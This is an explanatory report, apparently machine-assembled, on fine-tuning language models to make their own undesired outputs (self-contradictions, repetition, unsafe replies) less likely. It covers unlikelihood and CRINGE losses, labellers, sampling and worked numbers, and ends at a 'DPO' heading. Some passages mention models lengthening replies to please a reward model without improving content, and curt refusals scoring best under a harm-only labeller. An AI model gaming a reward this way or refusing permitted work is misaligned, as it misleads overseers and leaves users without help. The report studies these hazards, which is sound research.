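# Training language models against undesired behaviour with negative examples drawn from their own failures

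## What does it mean to train a model on its own failures?

A language model is a program that continues text. Training one on its own failures means collecting its outputs, marking the bad ones, and adjusting the model so that those outputs become less likely than good ones. Developers can then repeat the process on the adjusted model.

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) includes a conversation that shows this sort of failure. A person told a chatbot that they worked in a doctor's office and asked what it did for a living. The chatbot replied that it was a stay-at-home mom. When the person asked how many kids it had, it said it had none yet but planned to get married soon, which doesn't fit with what it had said two turns earlier. The people who chatted with the bots marked such replies, and three other annotators checked the labels.

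Nie and colleagues intended these conversations to test software that detects contradictions. A developer could also use the marked reply to retrain the chatbot, so that at the same point in the conversation the reply about having no kids becomes less probable and a consistent reply more probable. The developer would hope that the chatbot then contradicts itself less in unmarked conversations too.

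### How training changes probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes in the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A logit can be any number, so a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the total is fixed, lowering one token's probability must raise that of at least one other.

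In an invented example, the chatbot has written "I have", and only three tokens can follow: "no" with a logit of 2, "two" with 1 and "three" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one, then adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products get tiny very quickly, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

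$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the reply. This sum is the log-likelihood of the reply. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a reply with probability 0.01 and a log-likelihood of about −4.6. The closer the number is to zero, the more likely the reply.

Training changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its logits. Standard training takes text that people wrote and moves the weights in small steps, each in the direction that raises the log-likelihood of that text fastest. That direction is the gradient. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding gradient for the logits. For each token, it is 1 if the person wrote that token and 0 otherwise, minus the model's probability for the token. If the human text in the invented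 case continues with "two", the gradient is +0.76 for "two", −0.67 for "no" and −0.09 for "three". Adding these numbers directly to the logits gives "two" a probability of 55%, "no" 36% and "three" just under 9%.

Reversing the sign of the step makes a token less likely. In the original example, the reversed step lowers the probability of "no" from 67% to 54% and raises those of "two" and "three" to 35% and 11%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes these reversed steps, called negative gradients, as ubiquitous in fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already works.

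A real step moves the weights rather than the logits, and every prompt shares the same weights. So a step taken on one conversation also shifts the predictions in others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the shift. To a first approximation, the change in log-probabilities at a second prompt is the step size times three factors:

- the push on the logits at the prompt used for training;
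- a measure of how far the logits at the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way;
- the response of the log-probabilities at the second prompt to changes in its own logits.

The middle factor matters most for the loop. If it is close to zero, training on the stay-at-home mom conversation has almost no effect on a conversation about jobs. If it is large, both the correction and any damage carry over.

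### Why good text alone may leave a fault in place

Standard training "treats all training data as positive examples", as *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) puts it. The obvious remedy for a chatbot that contradicts itself is to add more text in which people don't contradict themselves, but this gives the model no examples marked as mistakes to avoid. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point about pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text with no true or false labels.

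Training on good text can also push a bad output down. In the invented case, training on the human text containing "two" lowered the probability of "no" quite a lot. But it also lowered the probability of "three", which would have been a good answer from a stay-at-home mom. The step pushes every alternative down in proportion to its current probability, whether it is a mistake or just something this person didn't write. Only much more text, with the right answers in the right contexts, could separate the mistakes from the good alternatives.

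Standard training also often uses the wrong contexts. It teaches a model to predict each next token after text that a person wrote, whereas a deployed chatbot continues text that it partly wrote itself. Small errors then build up in contexts the training data never covered. Welleck and colleagues name this as one of two flaws in the likelihood objective. The other is that the objective improves the fit of the whole distribution and puts relatively little weight on which token ranks highest, although many chatbots produce the top-ranked tokens. They were trying to explain why models repeat the same phrase in a loop, and they acknowledged other possible causes, including the model's architecture and the nature of human language.

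Contradictions are particularly difficult because they look so much like consistent replies. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) gave an ordinarily trained dialogue model a line from someone who loves watching baseball and basketball but does not like running, then compared two continuations. The model gave the tokens of "I love running" an average probability of about 1 in 25, and those of "I despise running" about 1 in 30 (both geometric means), so the contradiction was more likely. Li and colleagues suspected that contradictions get high probabilities because they share so many words with the line they contradict. If so, training on additional fluent text of the same kind would not obviously help.

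Larger models hadn't solved the problem by 2020 either. Nie and colleagues noted that year that chatbots with up to 9.4 billion weights still contradicted themselves. Models have changed a lot since then, but Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* that off-the-shelf language models playing patients or students often "contradict earlier statements".

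Labels have limits too. The research paper behind OpenAI's post, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that standard training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. OpenAI adds in the post that some errors would remain even with labels. For example, marking wrong answers won't help a program guess a pet's birthday from a photograph, because the photograph doesn't contain the answer. Contradictions are a more promising target, since everything needed to spot them is already in the conversation.

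### Examples, labellers and rounds

A negative example is a prompt paired with an output that developers train the model to make less likely after that prompt. In a positive example, they train the model to make the output more likely. The prompt is part of the example because an output such as "I don't have any kids yet" can be fine in most conversations but undesired in others.

This report uses "labeller" for the person, rule or model that decides which outputs are bad. The crowdworkers who chatted to the bots were labellers in this sense. A simple rule is enough for repetition, and Welleck and colleagues flag any token that belongs to a phrase the model has already produced. Adolphs and colleagues train a classifier, a smaller model that sorts outputs into good and bad, on examples that people have labelled. Abdulhai and colleagues use another language model, which compares each line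 of a conversation with every earlier line by the same speaker and returns 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent. The line's score is the lowest of these values, so one inconsistency is enough to fail it.

Labellers make mistakes, especially when contradictions are subtle. *RankJudge* (2026) is a tool that generates conversations with planted faults to test language models as judges. One type of fault is a self-contradiction in which "primary factor" in one turn becomes "one of several factors" in a later one. A labeller that looks only for directly opposed statements would miss it.

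Some labellers give a grade instead of a yes or no. Developers train a reward model, usually on human judgements, to give each output a numerical score that stands in for those judgements. Other data come as preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The preferred output may still be bad. If a chatbot gives two replies that each contain a contradiction and a person picks the one with the milder contradiction, the pair records only that this reply was the better of the two. A preference pair therefore carries less information about absolute quality than a positive and a negative example do.

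Outputs also differ in where they come from. On-policy data are sampled from the model being trained, in its current or a very recent state; "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for how a system chooses its actions. Off-policy data come from people, other models or a much older version of the same model. Nie and colleagues collected both kinds. They asked people to write a contradictory line on purpose in 17,713 dialogues, and these lines are off-policy for any chatbot. They also collected 764 dialogues between people and real chatbots, half of which end in a contradiction by the bot. Those replies would be on-policy for the bot that produced them, but only until someone retrained it.

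Strictly speaking, a model's "own failures" are on-policy negative examples, meaning undesired outputs sampled from the model being trained. Sampling a chatbot's contradictions yields ones it does produce, whereas a person may invent one that it would hardly ever produce. Retraining gives the model different habits and perhaps different faults, so the examples become outdated and the process has to be repeated. Each round consists of sampling the model, labelling its outputs and retraining it on them.

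### Retraining compared with filtering

A developer who has a good labeller could also leave the chatbot's weights unchanged. In reranking, the chatbot produces several candidate replies, the labeller scores them, and the user sees only the best one. Filtering is blunter and blocks any reply that the labeller marks as bad. Nie and colleagues tried reranking with BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion weights, using their contradiction detector to choose among up to 40 candidates.

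Reranking works on a model whose weights the developer can't change, is easy to switch off, and can't harm the model's behaviour elsewhere. But the system has to generate and score extra candidates for every reply, and reranking helps only if one of them is good. With beam search, a method that keeps a handful of the highest-scoring continuations, Nie and colleagues noticed that the candidates were often slight rewordings of each other, so when the detector flagged the first, it flagged many of the others too.

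The same goes for blocking repeated phrases as the model generates them. Welleck and colleagues object that this leaves the model's faulty probabilities unchanged and also removes repetitions that occur naturally in human writing. Retraining tries to correct the probabilities, so that a single sample from the model is more likely to be good. The two approaches can be combined, and the same classifier can be used for both.

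### Where the method came from

Training a system to give its own mistakes lower scores is older than modern language models. Welleck and colleagues trace the idea to algorithms such as the structured perceptron of 2002, which raise the scores of correct outputs and lower those of wrong ones, often ones the system itself generated.

He and Glass (2019) described an early version for chatbots in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. They wanted to get rid of malicious replies and stock replies such as "I don't know". Their method obtains replies from a trained model, checks each against a fixed criterion, and lowers the log-likelihood of those that fail. To catch stock replies, they treated any reply that made up more than a set share of the model's recent output, such as 1%, as a negative example. In preliminary trials, they found that they had to mix in ordinary training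 on human replies for the model to keep its original abilities. They kept checking fresh replies as training proceeded.

A few months later, Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a separate term to the training objective to penalise unwanted tokens. In one form, the model continues a passage of human text, and training penalises repeated phrases in the continuation. Li and colleagues applied the technique to dialogue. They used the model's own replies to train against repetition, but used sentence pairs from an existing labelled dataset to train against contradictions, so that part of their work is off-policy.

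Each of these methods used a criterion or a dataset built for a particular fault. In 2022, Adolphs and colleagues proposed a more general method called CRINGE (ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration). It works with any labeller that can sort outputs into good and bad, and they used the same procedure for unsafe replies, contradictions and open-ended conversation. They also made repeated sampling and labelling an explicit part of the method, adding the newly labelled outputs to the training data before each further round.

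## How does one round of the training loop work?

CRINGE makes a good base case, because later loops keep most of its steps and change the details. It needs a labeller and a dataset of prompts with outputs that people have marked as good or bad. Adolphs and colleagues allow for a human labeller but use a classifier trained on the original dataset. The procedure goes like this:

1. Train the chatbot on the dataset until it stops improving, so that good outputs become more likely and bad ones less likely.
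2. Run the trained chatbot on the prompts from the original dataset to get new outputs.
3. Have the classifier mark each new output as good or bad.
4. Add the new outputs and their labels to the dataset, then return to step 1.

In one of their safety examples, the prompt comes from someone who hates some unnamed people and hopes they die. An ordinarily trained chatbot replied that it didn't want them to die but wanted to see them "go out with a bang". If the model generated a reply like that in step 2 and the classifier flagged it, the reply would enter the dataset as a negative example for that prompt, while a sympathetic reply would enter as a positive example.

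In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted the loop to preference pairs. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, already fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations of following instructions, and trained it on 10,000 pairs that people had ranked. The resulting model wrote four replies to each of 20,000 further instructions. A reward model scored the replies, and Xu and colleagues kept the best and worst of each four as a new pair. They then started again from the fine-tuned model and trained it on the old and new pairs together.

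Both papers describe two iterations because they count the training on human labels as the first. The model trains on its own labelled outputs only once.

### Choosing prompts and sampling outputs

The loop can correct only the faults that its prompts bring out. Reusing the original prompts, as in CRINGE, keeps the replies similar to those the classifier was trained on, but it also limits the search for failures to the situations in those prompts. New prompts cover more situations and take little human effort, because nobody has to write or label replies to them. However, the classifier may then have to label replies unlike those it was trained on.

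The sampling settings determine which failures appear. The most important is temperature, the number the developer divides every logit by before applying softmax. In the invented example with "no", "two" and "three", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 changes the probabilities from 67%, 24% and 9% to 82%, 15% and 3%. If "three" were the start of a bad reply, the model would produce that reply a third as often at the lower temperature.

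Developers therefore tend to sample at a higher temperature in training than in use. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a temperature of 1 for training and 0.6 for evaluation. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), which uses a similar loop on models that design proteins, also sets the training temperature higher, to get more varied outputs. But some of the training effort then goes into failures that users would rarely meet.

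Adolphs and colleagues report using beam search with ten candidates to generate replies. Beam search finds replies to which the model assigns high probability, so it is good for finding typical failures but poor for finding rare ones. They also blocked repeated three-token phrases during generation. This does no harm when the target is unsafe replies, but a loop meant to reduce repetition would have to remove the block, because otherwise the generated replies would never contain the fault.

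Xu and colleagues used the same block in a separate experiment on repetition. For each passage, GPT-2 wrote one continuation with the block on and another without it, by always taking the most probable token. If the unblocked continuation repeated a three-token phrase, they paired it, as the rejected example, with the blocked continuation as the preferred one. This gave them 49,285 pairs without human labelling.

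### Labelling the outputs

A rule like this is exact and takes little compute, but few faults are so easy to define. Detecting unsafe or contradictory replies needs a classifier or a reward model.

The choice of labeller also affects what the model learns to do instead of failing. If a labeller scores only harmfulness, a curt refusal can score best. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tried to avoid this by using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They sampled 50 replies per prompt and paired the safe reply that best combined high helpfulness with low harm, as the preferred example, with the most harmful reply, as the rejected one.

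The labeller can stay fixed or change with the model. Adolphs and colleagues trained their classifier once, on the original data, so its mistakes could carry over from one round to the next. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a loop for production chatbots, adds each new batch of human preferences to the reward model's training data. The newer reward models did as well as the older ones on earlier batches, or slightly better. The paper attributes this to annotation guidelines that hardly changed, which suggests that updating a labeller is safest when annotators keep applying the same standard.

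### Which prompts give a usable contrast?

CRINGE can use every labelled output, since its positive and negative examples don't have to share a prompt. A method that needs a good and a bad output for the same prompt gets much less out of the same samples. Suppose each output fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the developer draws $N$ outputs for a prompt. They are all good with probability $(1-p)^N$ and all bad with probability $p^N$. The chance of getting at least one of each is therefore

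$$1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$$

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, use this formula for maths problems, where the outputs are right or wrong answers.

Take 1,000 prompts with four samples each and a failure rate of 5% on every prompt. The formula gives 1 − 0.8145 − 0.00001, or about 0.185, so about 185 prompts yield both a good and a bad output. Now suppose that training works and the failure rate drops to 0.5%. The same 4,000 samples yield only about 20 such prompts. More samples per prompt help, as these expected numbers of usable prompts out of 1,000 show:

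| Failure rate | 4 samples each | 16 samples each | 50 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 185 | 560 | 923 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 77 | 222 |

Xu and colleagues drew 4 samples per prompt and Zhang and colleagues drew 50. *BEACON* (2025) compares a fixed 16 samples per prompt with a method that draws between 3 and 16, depending on a stopping rule. At a failure rate of 0.5%, all of these choices require roughly 200 samples for each usable prompt. Spreading the samples over more prompts is slightly better. With 50,000 samples, 12,500 prompts at 4 samples each would yield about 248 usable prompts, compared with 222 from 1,000 prompts at 50 each.

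Failure rates vary across real prompts, which lowers the yield for a given average rate. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts fail half the time and the other 900 never fail, the average is still 5%, but only about 88 prompts produce a contrast at four samples each. Beam search violates the other assumption, independence, because its candidates are near-duplicates.

On maths tasks, a large share of samples can contribute nothing to training. Li, Chen and colleagues trained a model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that draws several outputs per prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the outputs score the same, the group doesn't change the model. With eight samples per prompt, the share of samples that contributed to training never passed 60%, and it fell to about 20% late in the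 run as more prompts produced only correct answers. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their maths samples for the same reason.

The simplest response is to skip these prompts, but those with only bad outputs may need the most training, while those with only good outputs probably need no more. Li, Chen and colleagues object to filtering out hard problems for this reason. In a safety loop, the skipped prompts would include those on which the chatbot always misbehaves. Zhang and colleagues discard any prompt for which none of the 50 replies is safe. CRINGE would keep all 50 as negative examples, but it would have no good reply of the model's own to contrast with them.

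When every reply is safe, Zhang and colleagues still build a pair. They reject an unhelpful reply if there is one, and otherwise the reply with the weakest combination of scores. Any method that keeps the best and worst replies by reward score can also form a pair whenever the scores differ. The fixed 16-sample procedure in *BEACON* drops a prompt only if all its scores are identical. So at a failure rate of 0.5% and four samples per prompt, a reward model could supply nearly 1,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts, but about 980 of those pairs would contain no failure. Such pairs may improve the replies in other ways, but they give the model little information about the fault the developer set out to remove. The total number of pairs doesn't show how many contain that fault.

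Another response is to move samples to the prompts where they are most likely to be useful. Li, Chen and colleagues estimate each prompt's success rate from the previous pass through the data and set the number of samples accordingly, with up to 93 for some hard problems. This raised the share of useful samples by 20–40% without increasing the total. *SERA* (2026) ranks prompts by their estimated chance of a mixed result and gives some prompts no samples at all. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) instead stops sampling a prompt partway through if a mixed result looks unlikely. All three are designed to make training more efficient. If applied to safety without changes, the last two would tend to abandon prompts on which the model fails very rarely, even if those failures were the most serious.

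### Asking the model for bad outputs

When failures are rare, a developer can also instruct the model to produce them. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, called their version of this NEAT. They had scored a widely used set of human preference pairs with a reward model and found few clear examples of what to avoid, because most rejected replies were only a little worse than the preferred ones. The scores differed by more than one point in about a quarter of the pairs, and by more than five points in fewer than 0.5%.

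For each question in a training batch, NEAT samples the model twice, once with an added instruction to be helpful and harmless and once with one to be unhelpful and harmful. A reward model scores both replies, which partly guards against the model ignoring the instruction. The replies then go into the training data under the original question, without the added instruction. The lowest-scoring reply for each question gets an extra penalty.

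Using an instruction to elicit bad replies avoids waiting for spontaneous failures, but the elicited replies can differ from the model's usual mistakes. In Qiao and colleagues' illustration, the question is whether hats keep you warmer in winter, and the elicited reply compares hats to ice cubes in the sun. The model being trained wrote this reply, but it would hardly ever give it without the instruction. The reply is therefore on-policy for the question with the instruction, but close to off-policy for the question alone. Making an already improbable reply less probable may do little to reduce the mistakes the model actually makes.

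*Just Say What You Want* (2024) elicits less obvious failures as training goes on. It generates the rejected replies with a prefix that requests an answer of a given score, and raises that score from 3 in the first round to 5 in the second and 9 in the third. The reasoning is that a model soon learns to tell a very bad reply from a good one, after which only closer comparisons are informative. A developer can also search for prompts that provoke failures without any added instruction.

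### Retraining on old and new data

Next the developer decides whether to keep the data from earlier rounds. Adolphs et al. and Xu et al. kept it. The human labels then continue to influence training, and the model still trains on examples of faults it has stopped producing, which should make those faults less likely to return. But an old negative example may show a habit the model no longer has. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) trains each round only on data generated for that round, and lists this as a limitation because the earlier data might have improved the results.

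As a compromise, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) drew 20 outputs per problem from the current model and 10 from the previous one, because the variety of the model's outputs fell quickly from round to round. The final model did considerably better than one trained only on outputs from the current model. The older samples were slightly out of date, but they helped because they were different.

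The developer must also choose which weights to start from. Xu and colleagues started both trainings from the same fine-tuned model. This removes any direct damage from the first training, which then affects the second only through the sampled replies. But the model has to learn everything again, so the old pairs must stay in the training data. Continuing from the latest model avoids this relearning but keeps the model's faults as well as its improvements. Adolphs and colleagues describe their second training as further fine-tuning, which suggests that they continued from the latest model.

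Some losses, such as the widely used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) loss for preference pairs, measure the model's changes against a frozen copy called the reference model. The developer can keep the same reference for all rounds, so that the loss measures the total change from the starting point, or replace it with the latest model each round, which resets the measurement to zero and allows the model to move further from where it started.

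Experiments don't consistently show that a fixed reference is safer than an updated one. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* reports much better results from updating the reference each round than from keeping it fixed, but also links the updates to the loss of variety. For models that handle images as well as text, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports better results from three stages of training with an updated reference than from a single stage of DPO. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments, a fixed reference made the model's answers more likely to shrink to almost nothing and its accuracy more likely to fall, but they got good results with a fixed reference on general instructions. The right setting therefore seems to depend on the task, and evidence from maths may not apply to safety.

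### How long should a round be?

The remaining choice is how much to train before sampling again. CRINGE is at one extreme, with safety and contradiction models that could train for up to 20,000 steps before producing new outputs. *AIPO* (2024) split the same amount of data into different numbers of rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave better peak performance and more stable training. One likely reason is that the pairs came from a more recent version of the model. Repeating the loop also made the replies longer, a known way to please a labeller without improving the content.

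Lanchantin and colleagues most directly measured the effect of how often the sampling model is refreshed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generated the training samples. The original model solved 47.4% of 500 maths problems. This rose to 53.7% after training only on the original model's samples, 58.9% with a refresh every 100 updates, and 58.7% with a refresh after every update. On general instructions, a language model judge preferred the trained model's replies over a baseline's in 53.2% of comparisons with no refresh, 81.6% with a refresh every 10 updates, and 83.1% with a refresh after every update.

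Most of the gain therefore came from refreshing the samples at all, and refreshing them constantly added very little. With general instructions, however, training became too unstable at 100 updates between refreshes, possibly because the set of 1,000 prompts was so small that the model went through it three times before getting new samples. The gains on instructions may also be partly due to the reward model's tendency to score long replies higher, although the judge's figures are corrected for length.

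Long gaps between rounds of sampling can work if the loss accounts for them. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) samples only four times over 4,096 updates, using a version of GRPO modified to handle older outputs. This saves much computing time because the system can generate outputs in large batches and rarely has to copy new weights to the sampling machines.

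## How does a training loss make a bad output less likely?

The most direct way to train against a bad token is the reversed step described earlier. Its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the bad token's log-probability. At a step size of 1, the step lowers the bad token's logit by $1 - p$, where $p$ is that token's probability, and raises each other token's logit by that other token's probability.

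The step gets larger as the bad token becomes rarer. It lowers the token's logit by 0.43 when the token's probability is 57%, and by 0.99 when it is 1%. The log-probability also has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it, and changing the weights for no benefit, long after the model has stopped producing the token. The losses below all lower the probability of bad outputs, and they differ mostly in what makes the step shrink.

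One invented example can illustrate most of these losses. A chatbot is playing someone who doesn't like running. It has written "I", and only four tokens can follow: "love" with a logit of 2, "hate" with 1.5, "avoid" with 0 and "teaspoon" with −2. Softmax gives them probabilities of 56.8%, 34.5%, 7.7% and 1.0%. The labeller has marked "love" as bad.

### Unlikelihood

The unlikelihood loss for a negative token is

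$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p_{\text{neg}})$$

Since $1 - p_{\text{neg}}$ is the probability of writing anything except the bad token, the loss compares that token with all the others taken together. For "love" it is −log(0.432), or about 0.84. A step of size 1 against the gradient changes the logits as follows:

$$\Delta s_{\text{neg}} = -p_{\text{neg}}, \qquad \Delta s_i = \frac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1 - p_{\text{neg}}}\, p_i \;\text{ for every other token}$$

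So "love" goes down by 0.57, and the other three go up by 0.45, 0.10 and 0.01, in proportion to their probabilities. This is the reversed step multiplied by $p_{\text{neg}}/(1 - p_{\text{neg}})$. The multiplier stabilises training by shrinking the push as the bad token becomes less likely. When the bad token has fallen to 1%, the push on its logit is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the reversed step. The loss can't go below zero, and the push on the bad token's logit can't exceed 1.

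These limits apply to one token at one position. To keep the rest of the model's behaviour in place, Welleck and colleagues add the ordinary loss on good text, with a weight $\alpha$ on the unlikelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, the cross-entropy loss, is just the negative log-probability of the good text.

### CRINGE

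CRINGE compares the bad token with a single alternative. Adolphs and colleagues take the model's $k$ highest-scoring tokens other than the bad one, draw one of them according to its probability, and treat it as the positive token for that position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CR}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{neg}} - s_{\text{pos}}}\right)$$

They used $k = 5$. If the sampled token is "hate", the loss is log(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.97. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the bad token's logit by $\sigma(s_{\text{neg}} - s_{\text{pos}})$, here 0.62, and raises the sampled token's logit by the same amount. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other logits don't change.

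The sigmoid equals $p_{\text{neg}}/(p_{\text{neg}} + p_{\text{pos}})$, so the push depends only on the two tokens' relative probabilities. It is close to 1 when the bad token is much more likely, one half when the two are equally likely, and 0.007 when the bad token's logit is five lower. As with unlikelihood, the push can't exceed 1 and the loss can't go below zero. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, the CRINGE term and the unlikelihood loss would be identical. Adolphs and colleagues also add the ordinary loss on positive examples, with a weight on the CRINGE term.

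This table shows both steps side by side, with "hate" as the sampled token:

| Token | Probability before | Unlikelihood: logit change | Probability after | CRINGE: logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love (negative) | 56.8% | −0.57 | 33.5% | −0.62 | 29.5% |
| hate | 34.5% | +0.45 | 56.5% | +0.62 | 62.1% |
| avoid | 7.7% | +0.10 | 8.9% | 0 | 7.4% |
| teaspoon | 1.0% | +0.01 | 1.1% | 0 | 1.0% |

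A token's probability can change slightly even when its logit doesn't. Here, the probability of "avoid" drops slightly under CRINGE. With a step one-tenth the size, it would instead rise slightly, to about 7.8%.

Neither loss contains any information about which alternative is right. If the model's second choice had been "adore", CRINGE would usually have raised the probability of "adore", and unlikelihood would have raised it more than that of any other token. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model is already good enough to offer reasonable candidates. When it isn't, the corrections have to come from positive examples.

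### Does unlikelihood promote poor tokens?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, argue that unlikelihood training "unintentionally boosts the probability of other irrelevant tokens", meaning tokens that are neither the correct next token nor one of those being penalised. This criticism partly motivated CRINGE, which generalises the loss they proposed. Their loss has almost the same formula as CRINGE, but its positive token is the next token in a human-written text, so it only works where that token is known.

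The claim is literally correct, since unlikelihood in the example raises the probability of "teaspoon", which makes no sense after "I". But it rises only from 1.04% to 1.10%, while "hate" gains 22 percentage points. Each step raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its probability, so the gap between "teaspoon" and the more probable alternatives keeps growing. Blocking "love" during generation and rescaling the rest would give "teaspoon" 2.4%, which is higher than unlikelihood steps on these logits can ever take it.

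CRINGE's advantage here comes from the cut-off at $k$ rather than from the comparison of two tokens. Suppose $k$ were large enough to include all three alternatives. The draw would pick "teaspoon" 2.4% of the time, and the step would then raise its logit by 0.98, because that logit is so far below the one for "love". The average rise would be 0.024 per step, compared with 0.014 under unlikelihood. With $k = 5$ and a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the draw excludes nearly all nonsense tokens. CRINGE can raise one only if it is among the model's five best alternatives.

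The ordinary loss also matters when both losses act at the same position, as in Welleck and colleagues' token-level method. That method trains on human text, raising the true next token and penalising words that have already appeared. The ordinary loss pushes irrelevant tokens down. Under Welleck and colleagues' gradient, with one negative token and $\alpha = 1$, irrelevant tokens go up only if the negative token has a probability above 50%. In the example, "love" is just over 50%, so if it were the negative token and "hate" the true next token, the combined step would raise "teaspoon" by 0.003. In a loop that trains on the model's own failures, nobody knows the right token at each position of a bad reply. The ordinary loss therefore acts on other replies and doesn't directly offset the rise in irrelevant tokens.

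Jiang and colleagues raise a more serious objection about using several negative tokens at the same position. Welleck and colleagues' token-level method penalises every earlier word in the passage except the correct next one. Suppose it penalises both "love" and "hate". The term for "love" raises the logit of "hate" by 0.45, while the term for "hate" lowers it by only 0.34. The logit of "hate" therefore rises by 0.11, and its probability rises from 34.5% to 41.9% even though it is penalised. This can happen whenever one negative token is much more likely than the others. It doesn't happen when training penalises a sampled reply token by token, because each position then has only one negative token.

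They also have some practical evidence from fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles. They trained it with token-level unlikelihood, followed by Welleck and colleagues' version for generated text. When they used the same learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of each step) as for their other models, the model wrote strings such as "blind blind blind blind", mixed with fragments of words, and they had to cut the rate to a tenth. Their own loss still gave readable text at ten times the rate that had failed.

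This shows that unlikelihood training can be fragile, but it doesn't identify the cause. The logit formulas describe a small step at one position, whereas real training changes weights shared across positions, so large steps can produce nonsense that the proportional formula wouldn't predict. The criticism is therefore right when several negatives are used at once, and plausible when training steps are large. For a single negative token with sensible alternatives, the gradient itself does little to promote nonsense.

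### Pairwise CRINGE

CRINGE and unlikelihood fade token by token. Xu and colleagues added a further control for preference pairs, based on how likely the two whole replies are. With $y_w$ for the preferred reply and $y_l$ for the rejected one, they define a margin:

$$M = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$$

A negative margin means that the model is more likely to produce the rejected reply. The margin controls a gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies the ordinary loss on the preferred reply plus the weighted CRINGE loss on the rejected one:

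$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = g \left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y_w) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CR}}(y_l)\right]$$

The gate equals 0.5 when the margin equals $b$ and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. $\tau$ sets how gradually it falls. With $b = -10$ and $\tau = 10$, which Xu and colleagues used in their first training on human preferences, the gate is 0.73 at a margin of −20, 0.27 at 0 and 0.05 at 20. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

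Because the gate itself depends on the weights, the gradient has two parts. Writing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}}$ for the part in square brackets,

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = g\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}} \;-\; \frac{g(1-g)}{\tau}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}}\, \nabla M$$

The $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}}$ term makes the token-level corrections described above, scaled down by the gate. The $\nabla M$ term widens the margin between the whole replies. A hard cut-off, which only switches pairs on or off, lacks this second term. Xu and colleagues got better results with the gradual gate and suspected that the extra gradient was the reason.

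Unlike the formula, their published code divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the reply, so that long replies don't produce huge margins. This affects the gate, because margins per token are small. If the experiments used this code, raising the margin from −1 to 1 in the first training lowered the gate only from 0.29 to 0.25, so it hardly distinguished between pairs. In the second training they set $\tau$ to 1. A margin of 0 then gives a gate of 0.00005, but such a pair still counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a margin of 1. The optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight's step for the typical size of its recent gradients, so a gate that is tiny for every pair need not stop the training. In effect it would set how much each pair counts relative to the others.

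Only the gate and the preferred replies keep the model near its starting point. The loss does not compare the model with a frozen copy or add a separate penalty for moving away. Xu and colleagues report no deterioration without such a penalty, but say it might help in other settings.

### DPO

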